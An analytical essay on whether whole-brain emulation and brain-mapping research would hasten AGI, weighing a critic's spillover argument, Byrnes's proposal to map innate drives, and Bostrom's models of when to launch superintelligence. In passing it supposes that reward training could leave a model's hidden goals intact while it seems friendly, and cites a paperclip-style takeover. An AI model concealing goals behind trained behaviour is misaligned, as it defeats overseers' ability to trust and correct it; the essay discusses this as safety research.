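The argument's first premise is that progress toward brain emulation will be gradual. So far, researchers have mapped a worm, then a fly, and are now working on pieces of mouse cortex. Progress would be sudden if a project instead spent 95% of its time building a scanner, collected no brain data during that time, and then captured an entire brain at once. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the company Eon Systems has since connected the Berkeley group's fly model to a simulated body, which rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon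 calls this a whole brain emulation, which overstates what it has built because the model can't learn. The company plans to emulate a mouse next.

Some parts of the brain are also much harder to emulate than others. Cells differ in how common they are and how deep they lie, and their activity occurs over very different timescales. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the LessWrong memo, divides this activity by timescale. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over the next second or so. Lasting changes in synapses take minutes to hours, and synapses grow or disappear over days to weeks. The longer a process takes, the more complicated its chemistry is and the less researchers know about it, so they will probably be able to emulate some of these processes well before others.

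The critic then argues that parts of a brain emulation will be useful before the whole is ready. A faithful copy of a person needs that person's memories, emotions and conscience as well as their intelligence, but an AI developer may want only the intelligence. Suppose researchers emulate a mouse, including the way its cortex learns. The emulated mouse would be harmless, but someone else could take the model of its cortex, make it a thousand times larger (roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons), and train it like any other AI. This would be most likely to work if Mountcastle was right that the whole cortex runs on one algorithm.

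A defender of emulation replied that even a chimpanzee emulation that became superintelligent would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critic, because a developer could use only the chimpanzee's cortex.

It may also be hard to tell when an emulation is complete enough to be safe. Scientists have no agreed standard for what counts as a "good enough" emulation, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. Researchers could therefore believe they had copied a person when they had copied only the person's abilities and manner of speaking.

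Finally, the critic expects AI developers to be the first to exploit any useful part. They have the chips, engineers and commercial motive, and Flourish is already looking for this sort of result. If emulation researchers published a better learning rule, AI companies could probably test it at large scale within weeks, long before anyone could use it to finish an emulation.

Progress will very likely be gradual and uneven. The claim about useful parts is less certain, because a part is useful to AI developers only if it improves on what they already have. Developers would benefit today from a rule that let networks learn from far less data, but they already have models that recognise objects at least as well as a mouse does.

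The critic answers that people who want emulations for safety usually assume an emulated person could do something that the AI of the time can't. If they are right, researchers must have moved that ability from a brain into a computer, probably before the emulation was complete, and AI developers could have taken it then. If they are wrong, there was little reason to build the emulation. But people might also want emulations because they trust them. A government might prefer emulated safety researchers to equally clever AI systems because it knows whom it copied. In that case, the parts of the emulation might add nothing to AI.

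Gradual progress also has some advantages. 80,000 Hours points out that emulations of simple animals will probably come first, giving society time to prepare for human ones. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience could produce high-bandwidth connections between brains and computers long before it produces a digital person, which might help with alignment. It's not obvious how much they would help, but the early benefits of emulation research need not all go to people building more powerful AI.

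### Ways to avoid the spillover

Keeping partial results secret until the emulation is finished could stop AI developers from using them. The critic doubts that anyone could run a project this way. By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would take 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak, including those who build the microscopes, and many years of animal experiments would have to come first. Most of these people would never see a learning rule, so secrecy isn't completely hopeless. But the scientists who did see one would have friends and former colleagues at AI companies, and other people would know where to look if they heard even a rumour that the work was going well. A secret project would also lose the help of outside researchers, which it would badly need for a problem this hard.

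Copying a brain without understanding it might seem safer. A photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read, and a perfect scanner might likewise copy a brain that nobody understands. Defenders of this idea point out that developers can inspect every weight in a language model and every number it computes, yet still can't give a general account of how it thinks. A complete copy of a brain might be equally uninformative. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a similar dispute among neuroscientists over whether foundation models, large networks that predict how brains respond, will help them understand how brains work.

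The critic replies that no real project could work blindly, because researchers would have to build and test models of small pieces of brain to find out what they were getting wrong. Besides, anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex, and a developer could enlarge and train that piece without understanding it. This seems right, since AI developers already build systems they don't understand.

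Others suggest leaving out whatever makes the brain learn. They argue that all the important computation in a large brain is electrical, because chemical signals travel too slowly, so an emulation could reproduce the fast electrical activity and ignore the slow molecular changes. This would give AI developers no new learning algorithm, but it would also leave the emulation unable to learn. The critic expects it to resemble a person for perhaps thirty seconds and to form no new concepts or lasting memories, which agrees with the memo's prediction for frozen emulations.

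Thousands of such short-lived copies might achieve more if each worked on a small piece of a problem and handed its notes to the next. The critic asks what a copy that lasts thirty seconds would add to a modern AI model, which can work for much longer. Nobody seems to have a good answer, so this approach loses most of the benefit in avoiding most of the danger.

The most tempting shortcut is to use machine learning to fill in whatever researchers can't measure. Suppose they know how the neurons in a human cortex fire but not how the synapses change. They could train a network to supply the missing rule by rewarding it whenever the emulation behaves as the original person would. But many different rules would produce the right behaviour for a while, and training would find whichever was easiest to reach. The emulation might behave like the original person at first, then become less human as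 it learned. It could also become more capable, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be a particular person. The critic thinks such a project would show AI developers how to turn pieces of brain into powerful and inhuman AI.

Research on flies shows that reproducing behaviour can be much easier than copying the mechanism behind it. According to Futurism, DeepMind researchers in 2025 used reinforcement learning to control a simulated fly's body instead of deriving the control signals from a real fly's wiring. This worked well for making a fly move, but using the same method in a human emulation would replace part of the person.

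Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer how neurons behave from their structure is more careful. They cite an experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. This is encouraging for models of electrical activity, but it doesn't show how that strength will change when the mouse learns. Researchers could also perfect a model of one neuron or one cortical column and reuse it throughout the brain. That would save an enormous amount of work, but a compact model that works throughout the cortex is just what Flourish is looking for.

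Choosing research that helps emulation more than it helps AI may be more practical. Better scanning might qualify, because evolution adapted the brain's wiring to the neurons it had, so the wiring may be of little use in networks whose units behave differently. The poor results from MICrONS wiring fit this idea. Better models of neurons would be more dangerous, because they would supply the neuron behavior that the wiring is adapted to. But scanning isn't entirely safe, since developers can also train networks to imitate recorded brain activity, as Li and colleagues did with mice. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes an exception for connectomics on related grounds, and the critic tentatively accepts that he may be right.

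### A day for $100 million

The critic accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience in recent decades, and explains this by saying that neuroscientists haven't yet been able to extract the brain's algorithms. On this view, a project that came close to a full emulation would give AI developers algorithms they could use. This is a reasonable position, but it is hard to test, because failures such as MICrONS are little evidence against it and there are no successes to support it.

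The author of the memo relies on the historical record instead and concludes that emulation research would hardly speed up AI at all. The calculation starts from the estimate that neuroscience supplies 3% of AI progress, which comes from the list of innovations discussed earlier. It then assumes that money for emulation contributes as much as other money for relevant neuroscience. If f is neuroscience's share of AI progress, T the number of years until AGI, I the investment and S the yearly spending on relevant neuroscience, then

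speed-up = (f · T) · I / (S · T) = f · I / S

The first bracket is the progress, in years, that all relevant neuroscience would contribute before AGI. The rest is the investment's share of the money spent in that time. An investment of $100 million is about 7% of one year's spending, so I/S is 0.07 years. Multiplying by 3% gives 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

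The central estimate of 0.8 days is the total effect of spending $100 million once, because T cancels out, as explained in the memo. The label in the memo's table, "per year of AI timeline", would be correct only if somebody spent $100 million every year. It would make the central estimate eight days if AGI were ten years away.

The 7% is also uncertain. It implies that the world spends about $1.4 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, but elsewhere the memo puts what appears to be the same spending at $2–4 billion. If the figure is $3 billion, the speed-up falls to about nine hours. Either way, the speed-up looks far too small to worry about.

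However, the memo's author calculates that the same $100 million would also have only a tiny benefit, reducing existential risk by three chances in a million. Dividing that by the speed-up of 0.0021 years (0.8 days) gives 0.14 percentage points per year. So if bringing AGI forward by a year raises existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from the speed-up exceeds the benefit of having emulations sooner. Many people who worry about AI would put the increase well above that. Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter, but a person who accepts both can't dismiss the speed-up as negligible and still treat the benefit as a reason to invest.

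### A small average can hide a large speed-up

Most neuroscience projects would make no difference to when AGI arrives, and a few might make a large one, so the average of 0.8 days isn't a forecast that AGI will arrive 0.8 days sooner.

The memo's alternative case assumes a 20% chance each decade of a discovery that would bring AGI forward by five years. This raises f from 3% to 10%, so investing $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 2.6 days on average. Over a decade the world would spend about $14 billion on relevant neuroscience, and $100 million is 0.7% of that. The investment therefore has a 0.14% chance of producing the discovery, or about one in 700, and otherwise has no effect on when AGI arrives.

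Five years is too high an estimate of the gain from a discovery if AGI is coming soon. If AGI is due in ten years, a discovery made after eight can bring it forward by at most two. If the discovery is equally likely at any time in those ten years, the average gain is 3.75 years, and the speed-up from the investment falls to 1.9 days. If AGI is due in five years, the speed-up falls to 1.3 days.

The critic would probably object most to the assumption that emulation research is typical neuroscience. Much of the relevant spending goes on questions that have little to do with how the brain learns, but an emulation project can't succeed without finding out how it learns. If money for emulation were ten times as likely to produce the discovery, the chance would be about one in 70 and the average speed-up about 26 days (before allowing for AGI arriving early). There is no good evidence for either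 a factor of ten or a factor of one.

The projects in the memo and in the critic's argument also differ greatly in size. The memo's $100 million might pay for an emulated insect. A programme to emulate a human might spend $30 billion, 300 times as much. If the speed-up grew in proportion, it would be seven or eight months with the 3% share and about two years with the 10% share. It probably wouldn't grow in exact proportion, and much of the money might be spent too late to affect AGI. But it is quite possible that the first $100 million would be almost harmless and the whole programme would be dangerous.

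The same research decides both how likely an emulation is and how likely the spillover is. Let p be the chance that a programme gets far enough to produce a partial emulation that AI developers can use, and q the chance that it then goes on to produce a whole emulation in time to help. Let G be the reduction in existential risk from the whole emulation and H the increase from the partial one. The expected reduction in risk is

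p · (q · G − H)

Extra money or talent that raises p makes the total larger but can't change it from bad to good. The total is good only if q is greater than H/G. For example, if a whole emulation would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and the partial one would raise it by 1, the programme is worthwhile only if q is above 10%. If the partial one would raise the risk by only 0.01 points, q only has to be above 0.1%.

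This explains why the memo's author is fairly relaxed about emulation research while the critic is alarmed. The memo's author thinks such research will achieve little before AGI, so p is small and the benefit and the harm are both small too. The critic is describing what would happen if p were large. Both think q is low, the memo's author because emulations would come too late, and the critic because a project would probably get stuck partway, so neither recommends a large investment in emulation now.

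A pause in AI development could raise q by giving researchers more time, but it would probably raise H as well. The 3% estimate assumes that engineers supply nearly all the rest of AI progress. If governments stopped most of that work, emulation research could become one of the main remaining sources of new learning algorithms. A defender of emulation argued that spillover hardly matters, because AI companies will reach superintelligence without help unless a ban stops them, and under a ban they couldn't use the results. The critic answered that a ban would be hard to enforce against people who work on theory or run small experiments. The critic is more convincing, because a ban on large training runs would do little to stop a few people from trying an algorithm that needed much less computing power, and such an algorithm is one of the main things they would hope to get from the brain.

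### Evidence that would help to decide

The emulated fly or young fish that Schons expects within a decade could provide a first test. If it can learn, engineers can try its learning rule in ordinary networks. The critic's argument becomes much stronger if the rule beats the best conventional methods, no simpler rule does as well, and the advantage grows with network size. If AI developers find nothing worth taking from a fly that learns, the memo's low estimate becomes more plausible. But a fly has no cortex, so a similar experiment with a piece of mouse cortex would be more informative.

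A mouse emulation could also test whether useful abilities emerge before the animal's character does. Researchers could see whether early versions learned to find food in a maze long before they cared for their young as real mice do. A long gap would suggest that ability is much easier to copy than character. If the two improved together, there would be less reason to worry about what others could do with an unfinished human emulation.

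AI companies' spending might also be informative. If they started buying connectomics laboratories and hiring people who study synapses, this would suggest that they had seen something valuable in that research. It would be weaker evidence than a published experiment, because investors can be wrong and Flourish raised its money before showing any results. Published experiments have a serious drawback, though, because by the time everyone had seen a learning rule good enough to prove the critic right, every AI developer could already use it.

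## Mapping the brain's innate drives to make AI safer

The critic of emulation research makes one tentative exception, for a kind of brain mapping that Steven Byrnes wants. Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a human would probably do harm. But he thinks neuroscientists could help make AI safe by finding out where human motives come from, and that this knowledge would be of little use to someone who only wants a more capable machine. If he is right, society could fund some brain research to make AI safer and treat any speed-up in AI as an unwanted side effect.

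Byrnes trained as a physicist and is a research fellow at Astera. (The critic lists Astera Neuro, which belongs to the same organisation, beside Flourish among the well-funded searches for the brain's core algorithm. So Byrnes's employer also supports the research he would most like to slow down.)

### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. The outputs of a region that learns from scratch are useless early in life and become useful only with experience, like those of a neural network before and after training. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem and thinks they make up more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits evolved for particular purposes, such as making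 pain unpleasant and food pleasant to a hungry animal.

The division is easiest to see in temporal-difference learning, which needs both a reward, r(t), and predictions of reward, V̂(t). According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem learns the predictions and the Steering Subsystem supplies the reward. In Schultz's experiments, the reward was a drop of juice, and the scientists decided when to give it. Outside the laboratory, the brain has to calculate r(t) from blood sugar, temperature, social surroundings and much else. Byrnes complains that nearly all the best algorithmically talented researchers study how rewards change what the brain learns and ignore how the brain calculates those rewards.

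Some evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that sort neurons from the whole mouse brain by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they largely repeat the same types with modest local variations. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. The paper compares the cortex to an artificial network that engineers improve by adding more of the same units, and the deep regions to software that handles tax rules, where every case needs its own code. The circuit for swallowing, for example, has to move dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway.

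Experiments also connect some of these cells to particular drives. By stimulating certain groups of cells, researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. In a few people, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity.

Chen and Macosko's review has not been peer-reviewed, and they took the idea of two subsystems from Byrnes, whom they thank for help with the writing. The atlases are better evidence because several groups made them and their results agree, though Chen and Macosko led one of them. But a region that controls breathing, swallowing and body temperature would need many cell types even if human kindness came from somewhere else.

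### From thousands of cell groups to a short list

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the Steering Subsystem well before they understand the cortex. If they understand the cortex first, people will be able to run a brain-like learning algorithm before anyone knows how to give it a drive such as compassion. He thinks this order is more likely, because the cortex attracts more of the talented researchers and is probably easier to understand, since it repeats similar circuits throughout.

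His case for connectomics begins with the amount of work left. He estimates that the Steering Subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking how lonely the animal is. A handful of specialised laboratories carefully characterise about ten groups a year. If there are 3,000, finishing at that rate would take 300 years. Even ten times as many laboratories would need decades.

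Most of the groups probably don't matter for AI, since an AI doesn't need reflexes such as swallowing. A wiring map could show, for instance, which groups receive signals about other animals and pass signals on to the dopamine neurons. If this narrowed 3,000 groups to 100, the same laboratories could study all 100 in ten years. Byrnes still expects the slow experiments to be necessary, because a wiring map alone won't show which cells are responsible for compassion.

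The same map would reveal much less about how the cortex learns, because wiring doesn't show the learning rule. Scientists have also written a great many papers about the cortex, so Byrnes expects a whole-brain map to add little that AI developers could use. The poor results from MICrONS wiring support his view. Scientists have studied the hypothalamus far less, except where a disease made it important, as obesity did for the hunger circuits.

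In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles are monogamous, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing their wiring might therefore reveal the circuits behind these social differences.

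The budget of $30 million a brain, including the microscopes, looks optimistic. Schons expects the first mouse connectome alone to cost a few hundred million dollars. Marblestone and Payne also have a stake in the proposal, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops this mapping technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio. The comparison between species might also be hard to interpret. Naked mole-rats live underground and are nearly blind, so much of their wiring will differ from a mouse's for reasons unrelated to cooperation. With so few animals, it would also be difficult to distinguish differences between species from differences between individuals.

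Time may be a bigger problem than money. Byrnes would ideally like a human connectome, because he suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees. In 2023 he thought it reasonable to hope for one in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones version around 2040, or 2050 or later if funding was short, followed by years of interpretation. He also thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within twenty years, so the human map could easily come too late to help make it safe. Animal maps could come much sooner, but they might leave out whatever is unique to humans.

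### What developers would do with a drive

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes expects the circuits behind human social instincts to compute fairly simple functions, which turn certain signals into certain reactions. He hopes researchers will identify those functions and explain how a lifetime of learning builds moral thoughts and behaviour on top of them. The developers of a brain-like AI could then include similar functions in its reward.

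Songbirds show how a simple drive might produce complicated behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) describes how a young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. The bird's dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected, and less when it comes out worse. The bird's genes don't have to specify the song, only a drive to match whatever the tutor sang. Similarly, a human drive to win the approval of people one admires could lead to different morals in different societies.

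Even if researchers found such a drive, developers would have to decide how strong to make it. Suppose an AI's reward is

r = r_task + β·r_social

where r_task is its reward for doing its job, r_social is −1 if it hurts someone and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength of the social drive. One plan earns 10 for the task but hurts someone, and another earns 6 and hurts nobody. The AI will choose the harmless plan only if 10 − β is less than 6, so β has to be above 4. If the harmful plan earned 1,000, β would have to be above 994.

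Animals partly avoid this problem, because many rewards shrink as an animal gets more of them. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to one that has just drunk its fill. If r_task could never go above 10 or below 0, any β above 10 would stop the AI from hurting someone for the sake of its task. Mineault and colleagues suggest that drives of this kind might prevent the disaster in Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. This is one of the more useful ideas in the literature, but developers could try it without mapping the brain.

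Human drives don't guarantee good behaviour. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own group, so they would copy only some drives and leave out others, such as aggression and the desire for power. Drives can also go wrong in new surroundings. Chen and Macosko give the example of people who inherited a taste for high-calorie food and now live among processed sugar. An AI with a copy of human compassion would probably face situations that differ even more from those in which compassion evolved.

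### The evidence for the wider programme

Inferring the brain's rewards is one of eight routes to safer AI that Mineault and colleagues assess. Three others involve computer models, one of sensory systems, one of whole animals, and one of brains in biological detail. They also consider programs that reason more like people, training AI on brain data, and training it in stages that follow evolution. The last route is using neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI systems. Mineault and colleagues favour research that improves safety without greatly increasing capability.

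Some of the most relevant experiments tune AI models on recordings of the human brain. In one that Mineault and colleagues review in their roadmap, researchers tuned three families of speech model on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models relied less on the raw sound of speech and got better at tasks that depend on meaning, which improved their capability but not necessarily their safety. Other researchers tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because they had too little data. As of the roadmap, nobody had clearly shown that tuning on brain data could directly make a model safer.

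Asking people questions also yields information faster than scanning their brains, and at much lower cost. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while the best result the roadmap lists for reading text from brain scans is about 7. Scans would therefore be worth using mainly to learn things people can't or won't put into words, such as a hidden motive.

Inferring rewards is also difficult because comparing artificial networks with brains can't yet show which goal a brain pursues. Researchers often train networks for different goals and check which network's activity looks most like a brain's. But a network that predicted the next word and one that translated German into English matched the brains of English speakers equally well, although the listeners knew no German. On nine sets of visual data, the best match between networks and brains hardly improved in six years.

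Dopamine recordings might work better, because rearranging the formula for the temporal-difference error, δ(t), gives

r(t) = δ(t) + V̂(t) − γ·V̂(t+1)

When a trained monkey gets its expected juice, its dopamine neurons don't respond, so the prediction error δ is 0. The monkey had predicted a reward of 1 and expects nothing afterwards, so the reward r is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. This calculation is difficult because researchers need to know the monkey's predictions as well as its dopamine activity. Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals, which change with the animal's state.

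The roadmap mainly recommends collecting far more data with far better tools. The number of neurons that researchers can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power that developers use for AI doubles every six to ten months. At these rates, five years would bring about a twofold increase in neurons recorded with electrodes, a ninefold increase with imaging, and at least a 64-fold increase in computing power for AI.

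Several of the recommended projects would advance AI capabilities as much as safety. Mineault and colleagues want a simulation of the whole mouse cortex and virtual animals that could pass the embodied Turing test. Byrnes would rather researchers leave the cortex alone, and the critic would call the simulation a partial emulation. So even people motivated by safety can recommend research that others in AI safety consider dangerous.

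### Whether research can be sorted by its effects

Byrnes separates safe research from harmful research by asking whether developers need its findings to build AGI. He complains that safety researchers often publish discoveries that alignment requires without noticing that AGI requires them too. Somebody would have made those discoveries before AGI anyway, so publishing them early mainly brings AGI closer. He argues that work on what an AI should want passes the test, because developers can build AGI without solving that problem. It may therefore never get solved unless people work on it deliberately.

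The critic accepts that work on reward functions sounds fairly safe but doubts that a funder can rely on this reasoning, because AI safety researchers have often promised a lot of safety in exchange for slightly faster AI progress, with bad results. Grantmakers didn't foresee those results and funded projects that turned out to be harmful. The critic compares them to buyers at a used-car lot who had better go elsewhere because, although there is probably a good deal on the lot, they can't tell which car it is.

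Byrnes agrees about the record and thinks people should be suspicious of anyone who makes such a promise. But he says they still have to examine the argument, and that the weight placed on avoiding a speed-up should be "high but not infinite". Otherwise almost nobody could publish anything on alignment. He points out that the critic once co-wrote a theoretical paper that would fail such a strict standard, and the critic now agrees that it probably shouldn't have been published.

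Elsewhere in the exchange, Byrnes says that almost everyone doing the most dangerous kind of AI research describes it as good for safety, and that most of them sincerely believe it. This helps the critic, because researchers who can fool themselves can presumably also fool a funder, who knows less about the work. Byrnes's test is still useful, because a funder can ask whether AGI could arrive without a given result. But answering that requires a theory of how AGI will work, and the experts disagree about that.

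The critic also thinks that research on drives may be safe only because it avoids the hardest part of alignment. A very intelligent AI could change its own thinking, and its developers would need to know whether its values would survive the change. The critic calls this property reflective stability and doubts that anybody can understand it without studying how intelligence works, which is the dangerous subject. Byrnes replies that each generation of people hands the world to the next without any such guarantee, and that it may be enough to give an AI a good disposition. The critic answers that children have human values because they are human, whereas developers would have to build an AI's values from nothing. This seems a fair objection to Byrnes's comparison, but knowing more about human drives might still help developers make an AI more like those children.

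Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about delay. The critic thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could hold back AGI for a long time. As a rough example, the critic says that a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment would not justify shortening a thirty-year pause by two years. Byrnes thinks a lasting halt would require stopping basic AI research everywhere, which he considers extremely unlikely, so he would rather prepare for AGI.

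A connectomics project would probably bring AGI forward by much less than two years, however. By the LessWrong memo's formula, spending $150 million on typical neuroscience brings it forward by about 1.2 days on average. If every year of earlier arrival added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe (an invented figure), 1.2 days would add about 0.003 points. The project would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by just one chance in 31,000. Even a sceptical funder might accept that trade-off, provided that connectomics is no more dangerous than neuroscience in general.

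Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up less than a tenth of the brain, would reduce the danger further by keeping the cortex out of the published data. It would also cost less. But many of the important connections run between these deep regions and the cortex, so a partial map would omit some of the information that Byrnes wants.

### If advanced AI is not brain-like

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which were not built by copying the cortex. If AGI grows out of them, a reward function designed for a brain-like AI might be of no use. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes answers that language models are not AGI and that, despite their test scores, they have large weaknesses in planning and carrying out long projects on their own. He expects AGI to have an explicit reward function, as the brain does. AI agents have improved very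 quickly at long tasks, so this answer is less convincing than it would have been a few years ago.

The research might also help with language models. Developers already train them with rewards, often based on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne think such training changes how a model behaves but may leave its hidden goals untouched, much as a sociopath can learn to seem friendly. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone argues that the brain's training signals are the part of neuroscience most likely to hold surprises. The brain may well have better rewards than people's ratings, but a circuit that responds to touch, smell or a familiar face is hard to turn into a reward for a program that reads text.

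The map would help mainly if AGI were brain-like, but that is also the case in which neuroscience would speed up AI the most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will be brain-like, and that neuroscience would supply 30% of AI progress in that case and none otherwise. The average is 3%, the same as the memo's estimate. If AGI were brain-like, $150 million of typical neuroscience would bring it forward by about 12 days, instead of the 1.2 days implied by the average. If each year of speedup adds one percentage point of risk, 12 days would add 0.03 points.

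Byrnes would say that a wiring map helps capability much less than typical neuroscience does, and he may be right. But even if it helps just as much, a 1% chance of finding a reward function that cut the risk by 10 percentage points would reduce the risk by 0.1 points on average, about three times the harm. The 1% is a guess, though, and the case for it depends much more on Byrnes's theory of the brain than on any experiment with AI.

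## What earlier arrival is worth against added risk

A funder who knows that a project would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days still has to decide how much that is worth and how much risk to accept for it. Nick Bostrom has published two nearly opposite answers, 23 years apart, that differ mainly in whose lives he counts.

### Future lives and a delay of ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and their energy is wasted until somebody uses it. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling these stars would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Someone who wanted the universe to contain as many good lives as possible would seem to have a strong reason to hurry.

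He concluded that such a person should care about safety instead. Suppose humanity has a chance p of surviving, and survivors would have T years in which to use those resources. A delay of d years that raises the chance of survival by Δ is worthwhile if

(p + Δ) · (T − d) > p · T

which is the same as

d < T · Δ / (p + Δ)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, p is 80% and Δ is one percentage point, humanity should accept any delay of up to about 12 million years. Bostrom's figure for one percentage point is "over 10 million years". Any realistic delay to technology would last decades at most, so on this view even a very small improvement in safety would justify it.

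By the same reasoning, bringing advanced AI forward by one year, a billionth of T, would make up for an added extinction risk of roughly one in a billion, and 0.8 days would make up for about two in a trillion. On an impersonal view, the argument for riskier research is therefore almost hopeless if the only gain is time. Supporters of the research would have to show that it makes survival more likely.

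Bostrom's result depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight. He thought it could still hold with some discounting of the future, but at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as one today, and the ten-million-year figure would no longer hold. The result also assumes that people can settle the galaxy, which nobody has shown.

### People who die while waiting

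A person-affecting view leaves out those trillions of possible people but counts the people alive now who would die during a delay. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if technology might stop ageing within our lifetimes, people now alive would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before it arrives. He didn't try to calculate the balance.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the value of earlier arrival against the added risk. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will probably die within months without it. The operation may kill the patient, but it may also give them many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

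His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

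(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These numbers are startling, but they compare developing superintelligence with never developing it, which is a weak alternative. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to want superintelligence eventually. It is more useful to ask how long to wait before developing it.

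### How long to wait for safety

In the next model, people face a yearly chance of dying m₀ before the launch and a much smaller one, m₁, after it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. His formula for the best date amounts to launching once that chance has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

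For example, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and P is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Waiting one more year would then cut the chance of disaster by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
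|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31, so his entry is probably a mistake. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow, because fast research is soon finished and extremely slow research achieves too little during the wait.

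The model's assumed death rate makes the best wait come out too short. Bostrom chose 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but only about 0.73% of people die each year, since most deaths come late in life. Using 0.73% lowers the acceptable risk in the example from 18.6% to about 6% and raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. That overcorrects, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the best wait is probably still well above 9.4 years.

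Bostrom calculates that if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait in the example becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7. If people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and launching then would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The most elaborate versions separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then much more slowly. The best pause is about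 nine months if the risk is 20% at the start of the five years, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could choose when AGI arrives. If it would normally take ten years and the risk starts at 20%, he concludes that they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Of all the models of delay, this one most supports riskier neuroscience, because under it almost any speed-up before AGI is valuable.

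That support depends on somebody being able to pause. Suppose competition makes a pause impossible, so the choice is between launching now at a 20% risk and launching in ten years, when research has reduced the risk to 12%. Without discounting, launching now gives the longer average life at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, but waiting gives the longer one at the actual rate of 0.73%, about 1,155 years compared with 1,120. The conclusion that AGI should come sooner is therefore much less secure than the advice to pause once it exists.

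### Objections to the surgery comparison

Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before taking such a gamble, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He expects most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to a thousand. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that a calculation can inform a decision without settling who should make it. This is reasonable, but his results also depend on what people want, and he based his estimate of their caution on studies of health choices, which don't involve the deaths of everyone a person knows.

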